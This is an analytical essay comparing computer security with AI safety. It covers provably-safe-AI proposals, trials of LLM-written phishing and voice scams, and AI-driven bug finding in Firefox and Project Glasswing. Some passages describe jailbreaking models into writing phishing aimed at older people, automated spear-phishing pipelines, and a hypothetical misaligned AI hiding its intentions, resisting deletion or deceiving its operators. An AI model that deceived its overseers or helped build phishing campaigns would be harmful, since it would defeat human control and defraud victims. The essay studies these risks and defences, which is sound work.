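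Coral, the security professional in the dialogue, imagines a program that receives one kilobyte of input at a time. Suppose that 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs make the program misbehave. A random input then has a 10^−2300 chance of causing misbehavior, so at a billion inputs a second the program would not fail by accident before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program may still find one of the bad inputs. Coral thinks this search matters more than the hostility behind it. Anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states that its designers never imagined, and an AI system looking for ways to reach a goal might do that without any human attacker.

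Yudkowsky distinguishes security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", which is imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, and encrypts it. But the computer needs the key to read the file, so a thief can steal the key too. A designer with security mindset stores only a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but infeasible to reverse. The system's safety then no longer depends on the file staying secret.

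Yudkowsky wants the same approach for AGI. The system should use only methods that an operator has approved, and it should suspend itself after a set amount of self-improvement and wait for approval, so that safety doesn't rely on an operator noticing trouble and pressing a stop button in time. This design still depends on nobody tricking the operator into saying yes. The dialogue comes close to this problem once, when the other character suggests that a user who chooses "password" as a password is a more likely danger than an obscure flaw, and Coral answers, "You have to do both."

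In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), Coral insists that nobody can add security to a finished product. She estimates that a careful project in new territory takes at least 50% longer than a careless one, or two years longer, whichever is less. Yudkowsky gives no data for this estimate, but if it is roughly right, a careful AI company will tend to lose a race against a careless one.

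### A penetration tester's lessons

A *penetration tester* attacks clients' systems with their permission, to find flaws before criminals do. A tester who had worked in attack and defence since 2000 drew lessons for AI in *Security Mindset* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. The tester used to tell programmers that security does not happen by accident, and ask them to imagine at least three ways to abuse every new feature, such as trying to pay −$100 to get a refund.

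The post's best example is about lists of forbidden behaviour. At one organisation, the tester reported the same flaw every year. The website displayed text users typed, so if an attacker typed program code, other visitors' browsers would run it. After each report, the organisation added filters for the code it described, and the tester then wrote code that the filters missed. The proper fix was to convert all user text into a form that browsers display but don't run. The tester still recommends making lists, because people often recognise the general solution only after seeing many examples.

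The tester also found that support from an organisation's leaders, including incentives, most reliably predicted how many security defects its software had. One company threatened to dismiss any developer who marked a defect as closed without fixing it. This is one person's experience, without figures, but it implies that an AI company's priorities may matter as much as its methods.

Taken together, Yudkowsky and the tester make roughly this argument:

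1. A system that nobody designed to withstand a kind of failure will fail in that way when something searches for the failure.
2. Advanced AI will face such searches, whether by attackers or through its own pursuit of goals.
3. Nobody can list every failure in advance, so blocking the known ones is not enough.
4. Full assurance would take formal proofs, which are impossible to get.
5. The first serious failure of a very capable system may be impossible to repair.

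They conclude that developers should expect disaster unless they design for safety from the start, without relying on foreseeing each attack.

### Whether proofs are impossible

The tester's claim about proofs is based on the halting problem, which does not prevent proofs about particular programs, such as the seL4 kernel. The tester's own experience also suggests that some flaws can be ruled out. Web applications stopped having one common memory flaw when their programming tools no longer gave programmers direct access to memory. With similar restrictions, the tester found ways to make roughly 80% of web vulnerabilities impossible to introduce.

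Size is the obstacle to verifying a language model. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments and reads exactly 100 of them, it can receive 50,000^100 different inputs, or about 10^470, far too many to try one by one. Proving a property like "harmless" would therefore require a shortcut, which nobody has. Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing tool, adds in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that even a small model, with a few billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts), is far too large for existing verification tools.

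*On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the stronger claim that even if somebody built a safe AI system, nobody could prove it was safe. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that a provably safe AGI would need an infeasible amount of computing power and noted that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. These are reasons to doubt that such a proof is possible, but they don't rule it out. The argument from security depends only on the weaker claim that nobody has such a proof for a large trained model, or knows exactly what the proof should establish.

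### Attacked software and trained models

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 5%, disputed the whole comparison in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He pointed out that trained models tolerate changes that would ruin ordinary software. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and it works almost as well if someone swaps two neighbouring layers, whereas swapping two steps of an encryption protocol would produce nonsense or a security hole. Researchers can also train copies of a model on two different tasks, add together the changes in the weights, and get a model that is good at both.

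These examples show that models withstand careless changes. Security specialists worry about inputs chosen on purpose, and a system that withstands careless changes can still be helpless against those, as Coral's program was. ChatGPT was an early case. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that it went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety rules within a day of its release.

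Pope accepts that users attack models, but his better argument is that nobody attacks the training process. If a security product blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers study it and soon get past it nearly every time. If an alignment technique gives a model good values 99% of the time, the training process does not adapt to defeat it. Pope therefore considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

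He is right about adaptation, but whether 99% is good enough depends on how often developers use the technique and what happens when it fails. If each of 100 training runs has an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. That may be tolerable if developers can recognise the dangerous system and delete it, but not if it can hide its intentions or resist. Pope concedes that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, and says that developers should avoid creating one. Yudkowsky agrees with that goal, but the two disagree about how likely training is to produce such a system, and the history of computer security provides little evidence about that.

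Pope also argues that good values do not require perfect resistance to manipulation. Extreme pain or exhaustion could make even a very moral person behave badly, so what matters is whether the person tries to avoid such situations. He expects a well-trained AI to protect itself in the same way. But avoiding an attack requires noticing it. The three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a fake page, though they presumably did not want to give them away.

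Flaws in a model also differ from flaws in a program in that nobody wrote them. A programmer can usually trace a software flaw to particular lines and change them. Developers who find a bad behaviour in a model can train it on examples of that behaviour, but they cannot easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only corrected the behaviour in those examples. In this respect AI looks harder to secure than software, but Pope observes that models often become more robust as they grow, which is seldom true of programs.

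The comparison with software security gives least support to the claim that a failure may be impossible to repair. Organisations usually survive breaches. The tester cites the retailer TJX, whose share price recovered quickly after one of the largest data breaches in history. When users find a way round a chatbot's rules, its developer can retrain or withdraw it. The tester and Yudkowsky fear a future system that does irreversible harm the first time it fails. That may happen, but no software breach has been a disaster on that scale, so the argument for it has to be based on what such a system could do.

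*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) similarly criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for relying on vague theoretical arguments, illustrated with parables and analogies, where readers would expect evidence. An analogy with security can show how a system might fail, but it is poor evidence of how likely the failure is.

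Better evidence is hard to get, partly because alignment researchers rarely agree on when something has failed. A penetration tester who reads a secret file has plainly broken the system. Pope contrasts this with Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train AI to value signs of human happiness, such as smiling faces. Yudkowsky predicted that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Pope doubts both that Hibbard's plan would work and that Yudkowsky's prediction is right, and nobody has an experiment that would settle the matter.

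### The proposal to prove AI safe

Other researchers accepted the comparison with security but drew a more hopeful conclusion. They suggested that engineers who cannot foresee every attack might still be able to prove that whole classes of attack will fail. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that such proofs are the only way to build AGI that people can be sure of controlling.

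In their plan, a neural network first learns how to do a task. AI tools then extract the method from the network and rewrite it as ordinary code, together with a proof that the code meets a specification that people control. Computer chips would check the proof and run only code that had one. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the code, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. One existing proof checker is only 300 lines long. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which a network had learned to add. His group's software turned the network into a short program, which the researchers proved correct for all numbers.

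Tegmark and Omohundro support their claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI with a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. He proved that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find. This is correct in principle for a finite machine, but the proof could be too long to write down, so failing to find one does not show that a flaw exists. Even a complete proof would not rule out attacks like Spectre, which exploit differences between the real machine and its description.

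Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader scheme with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Given the world model, a *verifier* either proves that the AI meets the specification or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

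The scheme allows for mistakes in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier has proved an AI safe for n steps, the AI is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

The guarantee for 10,000 steps is about 99% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in 10,000. The guarantee also requires knowing ε, which is difficult in situations nobody has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend verifying AI for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready to take over.

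### Objections from biology and engineering

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to check the lander's software for certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

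Proving safety is even harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to run only when given a proof of safety. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people could require simulating a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection and guesses that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

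A commenter on Dickson's post objected that he had attacked an exaggerated version of the idea. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes the example of a DNA machine that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving this does not require simulating bodies. The correction is fair, although Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the broader version, in which an AI would verify that the risk of harm from any given sequence is below a set limit. The penetration tester would recognise the weakness of the narrower version. The proof would guarantee only that the machine refuses the pathogens on a list, so an attacker could design one that is not on it.

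Dickson adds that a buyer would have to check that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. He doubts AI will help in time, because the hardest work is in the models and specifications. By 2026 AI systems were writing long computer-checked proofs, much as Tegmark and Omohundro had expected, but this does not answer Dickson's objection about models and specifications. Hatfield-Dodds likewise thinks a world model leaves the problem unsolved, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly which threats are plausible, with formal verification as one method among several.

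Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI can be proven safe. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on their book's website, they say they are not calling for such a proof. They consider it probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works.

### Operators in the world model

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with computer security, where they say it is "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues list such a login among their "low-hanging fruit". But this kind of login would have let in the caller in the hypothetical help desk breach, because she had a valid password.

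To cover deception, the proof has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a world model will often need to describe human behaviour, and that an accurate, understandable model of a person may not be achievable. They suggest *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists everything a person might do without assigning probabilities to the actions. The verifier must then show that the system is safe whichever action the person takes.

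This is rigorous but very demanding. If an operator can copy a secret file and send it to a stranger, the listed actions include doing so, and no verifier can prove that the file stays secret. The designers can remove that ability, which also prevents legitimate transfers. Or they can assume that the operator never misuses it, but then the proof depends on an assumption that a caller can make false by persuading the operator to send the file.

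Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGI to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they don't want small groups to control anything that could cause a catastrophe. They prefer secure hardware that allows a dangerous action only under conditions fixed in advance, with further rules, such as a voting procedure, for changing those conditions. An attacker could no longer succeed by deceiving the person on duty, but could still try to deceive the people who write the conditions or vote on them.

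Designers can also assume that an attacker deceives only some of the people involved. Suppose a company releases a secret file only if two of three officers approve. The world model lets any one officer do anything, while the other two approve only genuine requests. A verifier can then prove that deceiving one officer is not enough. If a false story persuades each officer independently with probability p, the chance that it persuades at least two is

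3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each of three officers independently has a 2% chance of being deceived, the chance that at least two are deceived is about 0.1%. At 31%, the click rate for the vacation email at UC San Diego Health, it is about 23%. Neither figure is a forecast, because clicking on a link is a much smaller mistake than approving the release of a secret. The officers may also share training and blind spots, so a story that persuades one is more likely to persuade another. Designers would have to estimate these probabilities by testing people, because the proof assumes, without showing, that no more than one officer is deceived.

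## 2022 to 2026: language models write the phishing messages

To deceive a particular person, an attacker has to research them, invent a story that fits, and answer their doubts. This used to take a person's time for each victim, so criminals mostly sent everybody the same crude email and saved the careful work for a few valuable targets. Language models, which reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022, can do most of this work for a few cents.

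*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much automation saves. Researching four people by hand and writing each of them an email took about 34 minutes a person, including 23 for the research. The automated tool did the same work for about four cents. Its profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of the people it looked up, but for 4% it described the wrong person.

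### Click rates in the trials

The same researchers, who included Bruce Schneier, then tested whether phishing emails written by language models worked. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect marketing emails, and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12% for a generic email, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

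Each group had about 25 people, so the 54% for automated emails is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 71%. The experts wrote one good template for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the tool wrote a separate message for each person. The trial therefore does not show that the tool could match an expert who researches every target.

These results are now dated, although Heiding et al. (2026) republished them in a journal this year, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*. At the time, they marked a change from an earlier trial with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models*, in which emails by GPT-4 reached at most 44%, against up to 79% for emails people wrote using psychological techniques.

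A much larger trial produced lower figures. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to the 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Given only an email address, their program searched the web, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed a message. Of the 3,177 such emails that arrived, 330 (10.4%) got a click. The study's own figure of 10.0% includes emails that never arrived. A researcher experienced in phishing, who spent seven minutes on each target, got 24 clicks from 99 emails (24.2%). Generic emails got about 4%, whether a person or a model had written them.

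Czybik and colleagues conclude that automated personalisation almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Most people who received a generic email had no public information online, and such people clicked on generic emails less often than the others did. In six small groups of people who did have public information, an average of about 5.9% clicked on generic emails. Personalisation raised the click rate to a little less than double that figure.

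More information about the target did not make the program's emails more effective. People with the longest profiles clicked about half as often as the rest, apparently because the models paraphrased long profiles until little in them was recognisable. These people may also have been slightly more careful, since they clicked a little less on generic emails too.

Accurate details seem to help. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers for their job, a colleague's name and a current project, and had GPT-4o write phishing emails from the answers. Participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when GPT-4o was given only their employer, and 43.0% of the time when it was given all the details. Wrong guesses made them less willing to open it, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to somebody who never writes any. Participants knew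 every email was fake, so the study measured stated intentions rather than actual clicks.

Tailored emails may also make staff reports a weaker defence. Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% to 28% as the emails included more details. If every employee receives a different text, a security team can't respond to one report by deleting identical copies from other inboxes.

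*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports the trial on older people, which made headlines because the researchers ran it with Reuters journalists. They sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked on a link. The trial shows that AI-written phishing emails can fool older people, but it included no human-written emails, so it doesn't show that the AI-written ones fool them more often. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more cautious.

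Heiding and Lermen also tested whether six models would write phishing emails aimed at older people. Claude and GPT-5 were the least willing. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of requests in one or more of the four categories tested. Better refusals can't fully stop models from writing phishing emails, because a phishing email can have exactly the same wording as a genuine invitation.

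Ethical limits on the studies make it hard to estimate breaches from any of these rates. The researchers did not test what happened after a click, since they could not let anyone lose a password or money. The German university did not let its staff opt out but warned them that a test was coming, which probably lowered the click rate. Francia and colleagues used an open survey because deceptive emails naming real colleagues could have harmed people at work.

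None of these trials used the strongest models of 2026. Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card, and ChatGPT wrote better profiles when they tried it on a few volunteers. A well-equipped attacker could therefore probably achieve more than their 10.4% now.

### The return on one target

Whether personalisation pays depends on its cost as well as on clicks. An attacker's expected return on one target is

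E = p × q × m − c,

where p is the probability of a click, q the probability that a click leads to a payment, m the size of the payment, and c the cost of reaching the target.

The click rates below come from the German trial. The other numbers are assumptions, mostly from an economic model published in 2024. Heiding and colleagues, who built the model, set q at 2.35%, the median rate at which clicks become sales in legitimate online marketing, and m at $136, an industry estimate. A click is then worth q × m, or about $3.20. Sending an email costs one cent, automated writing costs another three cents, and the attacker's time costs $5.47 an hour, an average Russian wage.

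| Message | Click rate (measured) | Cost per target (partly assumed) | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 5.9% | $0.01 | $0.18 |
| Tailored by hand, seven minutes | 24.2% | $0.65 | $0.13 |
| Tailored automatically | 10.4% | $0.04 | $0.29 |

On these assumptions, the automated email does best financially, although people click on the hand-written one more than twice as often. At an average American wage, the hand-written email would lose more than $3 per target.

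The most profitable kind of email depends on the value of a click. If a click is worth less than about 70 cents, the generic email does best, and above about $4.40 the hand-written one does. At a company where the average click is worth $100, writing by hand would bring in almost $24 per target and automation about $10. So automation matters most for ordinary people, whose clicks were never valuable enough to justify seven minutes of manual work. Attackers could already profit from writing by hand to a payroll manager, or to an engineer who can copy an AI company's models.

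This would change if a model matched the human expert's 24.2% click rate at a cost of four cents an email. Automation would then be more profitable than the hand-written email whatever a click is worth, and more profitable than the generic one if a click is worth more than about 16 cents. The 24.2% comes from only 99 emails, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%.

The table leaves out the cost of building the tool, which Heiding and colleagues put at $16,120. They calculated that, at their own click rate of 54%, an attacker would recover this after about 10,000 targets. At the German click rate, it would take about 55,000. AI coding tools have presumably made such a tool cheaper to build since then.

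### Phone calls and long conversations

A human caller can respond to a target's doubts but can speak to only one target at a time. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that removes this limit. It transcribes what the other person says, has a language model compose a reply, and speaks the reply in a synthetic voice. The researchers recruited 240 people to play employees of an invented company and answer the program's calls. Of these, 52% gave away sensitive information, and each success cost the attacker between $0.50 and $1.16.

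The participants had only made-up secrets to protect, so the 52% is weak evidence about real employees. The differences between groups are more informative. Without a warning, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% of those who had received the strongest warning. That effect is far larger than the field trials of phishing training found, but a warning in an experiment's instructions is much fresher in people's minds than a course taken months ago.

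*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,100 American adults. Each heard a recording or read a transcript of one scam call, voiced by one of six AI systems or by a person. Overall, 16.5% said they would do what the caller asked or were unsure. The figure reached 36.1% for a call that used a cloned voice to impersonate a sister in distress. Counting "unsure" as compliance inflates these numbers, and participants could not talk with the caller.

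The best synthetic voices sounded about as natural as human ones. Participants identified human callers as human less than half the time, so they seem to have become suspicious of all callers rather than good at recognising AI. The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded.

*AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, the researchers' online summary, estimates that a human caller on American wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the AI systems would make $1 to $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. Even the most profitable would have to call nonstop for 226 days to recover its development cost. Heiding and colleagues therefore consider cheap automation the main risk, rather than "superhuman" persuasion.

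However, American wages are a poor guide to what criminals pay. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of scams that begin with a false romance, describes compounds where trafficked or coerced workers each handle dozens of conversations. Replacing them with AI would save less than the wage comparison suggests. In the study's seven-day chat experiment, participants did not know that they might be talking to an AI. They did what the AI partner asked in 46% of cases, compared with 18% for human partners. This is some evidence that AI can already win trust better than a person can, although the human partners may have been less skilled than a practised swindler.

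### Deception with AI outside the laboratory

The best-known fraud of this kind happened in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering firm. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with *deepfakes*, or AI-made imitations, of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had been suspicious of the original message, but the call convinced him to make 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million.

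A Hong Kong police officer said he believed the fraudsters had prepared the fakes from existing videos. If so, the case shows that forged faces and voices can overcome an employee's doubts, but it does not show that AI could have kept up a live conversation. The payment system carried out an authorised employee's instructions, so flawless software would not have prevented the loss.

Most known uses of AI by attackers are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity suggested that their users worked for Chinese intelligence. The users had ChatGPT draft polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, adjust the tone and add references to particular institutions. They failed to correct some obvious giveaways, such as implausible contact details. OpenAI concluded that they had gained speed and fluency but no new capability. The company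 has an interest in that conclusion, and it can observe only its own service. The users were also looking into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

In the data for Verizon's 2026 report, the median attacker had researched or used AI help for 15 documented techniques, and some for 40 or 50. Most of the malware that attackers developed with AI used well-known techniques, with a median of 55 existing programs that did the same thing. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. But familiar methods already work against most organisations, so attackers can do more damage by using them faster and more often.

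Mandiant judged that 2025 was not the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. But a breach can involve both AI and human failure, as when an employee believes an AI-written phishing email. Investigators who find that a password was stolen can seldom tell whether a person or a model wrote the message used to steal it, so Mandiant's records could look much the same even if AI had written most of the emails.

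The breach counts give Mandiant some support. Phishing emails' share of break-ins fell from 14% to 6% in Mandiant's cases between 2024 and 2025, and stayed at 16% in the last two editions of Verizon's report. That share should have risen if AI had made the emails much more successful. Neither count shows a surge in breaches from AI-written email through 2025, although a share can fall while the number of attacks grows, and some of these attackers may have moved to the telephone.

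### Filters and warnings

Defenders can use language models too. In their 2024 study, Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It caught 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the 18 genuine ones. The ones it missed were all everyday phishing emails from online databases, of which it caught 81%. It caught every AI-written email, but the researchers had made them all with the same tool and similar instructions, so they may have been unusually easy to recognise.

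Eighteen genuine emails are far too few to measure the rate of false alarms. Even a model that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine emails would have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting all 18 right. A much lower rate could still be a problem, since a filter that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of UC San Diego Health's 30 million monthly emails would produce about 30,000 false alarms a month.

Ordinary filters did much worse on tailored emails. The German university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 test emails that Czybik and colleagues ran through it. They point out that a filter could have caught the campaign once somebody noticed the recurring sender names. But attackers can change such details, and Heiding and Lermen note that attackers can also rewrite an email until the defender's own model accepts it.

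Staff warnings, such as the one-line notice that Lain and colleagues tested, depend on the same detection. A phishing-resistant login works no matter how persuasive the email is, but it would not have helped at Arup, where the employee used his own access to make the payments. A rule requiring someone to confirm every large transfer by calling a number already on file might have helped.

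## 2024 to 2026: AI finds software flaws and writes correctness proofs

While criminals were learning to write phishing emails with language models, security researchers were trying to find flaws in code with the same models. The usual automatic method for finding flaws, *fuzzing*, runs a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. It tends to miss flaws that are triggered only by an unlikely sequence of steps. People find those by reading the code and reasoning about it, which can take an expert months.

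In October 2024 Big Sleep, a Google project that uses a language model to look for software flaws, found a previously unknown one in SQLite, a widely used database program. In August 2025 DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. According to DARPA, the finalists found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

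Most people who maintain free software saw little of this progress at first. Instead, they received a flood of plausible AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Josh Aas of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group writes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that since early 2026, AI-written reports have usually described real bugs, though they often gave the wrong severity.

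### 271 repairs in one version of Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has described its use of AI to find software flaws in more detail than any other organisation. In February 2026 its engineers used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 C++ files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the scan produced 112 reports, including 22 of security flaws, 14 of them high-severity.

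Mozilla then built its own system around the models. It works roughly like this:

1. The system gives the model one file, tells it that the file contains a bug, and asks for a test that triggers the bug.
2. The model writes a test and runs it. If nothing goes wrong in the browser, the suspicion was probably mistaken and the system drops it.
3. The system removes duplicates, and engineers assess what is left, write a repair and check it.

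The second step was crucial. Mozilla had previously asked older models such as GPT-4 to find flaws only by reading code, but checking the false alarms took too much time.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic (2026) judged could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. Because of the danger of misuse, Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Mozilla had early access, and Firefox 150, released later that month, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. One had been in the code for 20 years. Another, which years of fuzzing had missed, could be triggered just by a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, the highest number that 16 bits can hold.

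Mozilla's engineers rated 180 of the 271 Firefox flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* had incorrectly inferred that many were probably minor or did not qualify for a public entry, because the official list of repairs in Firefox 150 credited only three entries to Claude. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explained that those three entries were for older reports from Anthropic's staff and were not part of the 271. Mozilla groups the flaws it finds itself into shared entries, and three of these for Firefox 150 covered 316 flaws, including the 271.

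High severity here means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the flaw, not that an attacker could take over a computer with it. Firefox runs each website in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take control of that process and another to get out. Mozilla also bases the rating on the kind of crash, without testing whether anyone could build an exploit. The 180 flaws are serious, but they probably give attackers far fewer than 180 ways to take over a computer.

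Some researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by tampering with the templates from which the browser's trusted part builds its objects. Instead of repairing each case, Mozilla made the templates unchangeable by default. This design change also stopped attacks that nobody had listed. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI models tried this route many times and failed.

### Whether the defects run out

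Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that flaws in Firefox are "finite" and that defenders can finally "find them all". It argues that attackers have had the advantage because they can spend months of expert work on finding a single flaw, while defenders cannot do the same for every file. If a machine can cheaply find any flaw an expert can, defenders can search everything first. Mozilla saw no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot. It also said that an elite researcher could have found every flaw it had seen from the model.

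It is trivially true that a program of finite length has finitely many flaws. Whether one model can find them all is an empirical question, and there has been one informative test since. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that a model from another company found 81 more. If GPT-6 Cyber catches a share q of the flaws present, then 81/q were there for it to find, and

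81 × (1 − q) / q

are still there. If q is 70%, about 35 remain, and if it is 30%, about 190. Nobody knows q, and some of the 81 may be in code written since April. But the first pass clearly did not find everything, and Mozilla itself wrote in May that it had not reached the bottom.

New code also adds new flaws. Mozilla plans to scan each change before it becomes part of the browser, which should catch many of them early. In a footnote to its claim, Mozilla concedes that AI-written code may become too complicated for people to understand, and that the complexity of bugs may grow faster than the ability to find them. So the number of flaws in a well-kept program may fall a long way and then level off. Most software has no paid engineers, no test system and no design that people can follow, so Mozilla's claim is most plausible for programs like Firefox, which has all three.

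### Reported flaws and repaired flaws

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. By October, Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws found between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of its partners and thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

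Outsiders cannot check those numbers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and found it odd that almost nothing had been patched. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that outsiders can measure only the flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read. No public count includes the flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes in its own products.

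For open-source software Anthropic publishes running totals. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
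| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not passed. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing the fix. Many were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason no longer explains much, because by November more than five months had passed since the May count. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, about 60% of the 1,596 reports made by then still had no patch that Anthropic knew of. Some of those presumably never needed one, because 1,129 of the 1,596 had gone to maintainers without a human check.

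The quality of the reports is disputed. Anthropic pays security firms to check a sample, and they confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argues that this rate is implausible because Anthropic's own ledger lists 1,654 findings as duplicates and another 419 as withdrawn. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer won't fix it. The 94.2% also excludes the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers. Of the 34 published reports that Anthropic's automatic scanning service sent to curl, a widely used file-transfer program, the maintainers rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had not yet assessed nine.

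VulnCheck also overstates its case. Using the ledger, it counts only 15 new repairs between early September and November. Anthropic's main count of patches rose from 421 to 629 over the same period, and VulnCheck's own researcher had quoted the 421. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) makes a better criticism, which is that Claude rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes and the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Maintainers may have reasons to play flaws down, but the independent firms also lowered many of Claude's ratings. Most of the findings are probably real bugs, and perhaps half are as serious as Claude rates them.

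### A backlog, month by month

Whether all this makes anyone safer depends on how fast the repairs follow. Let B be the number of reported flaws without a patch, F the number reported in a month and R the number patched. A month later the backlog is

B + F − R.

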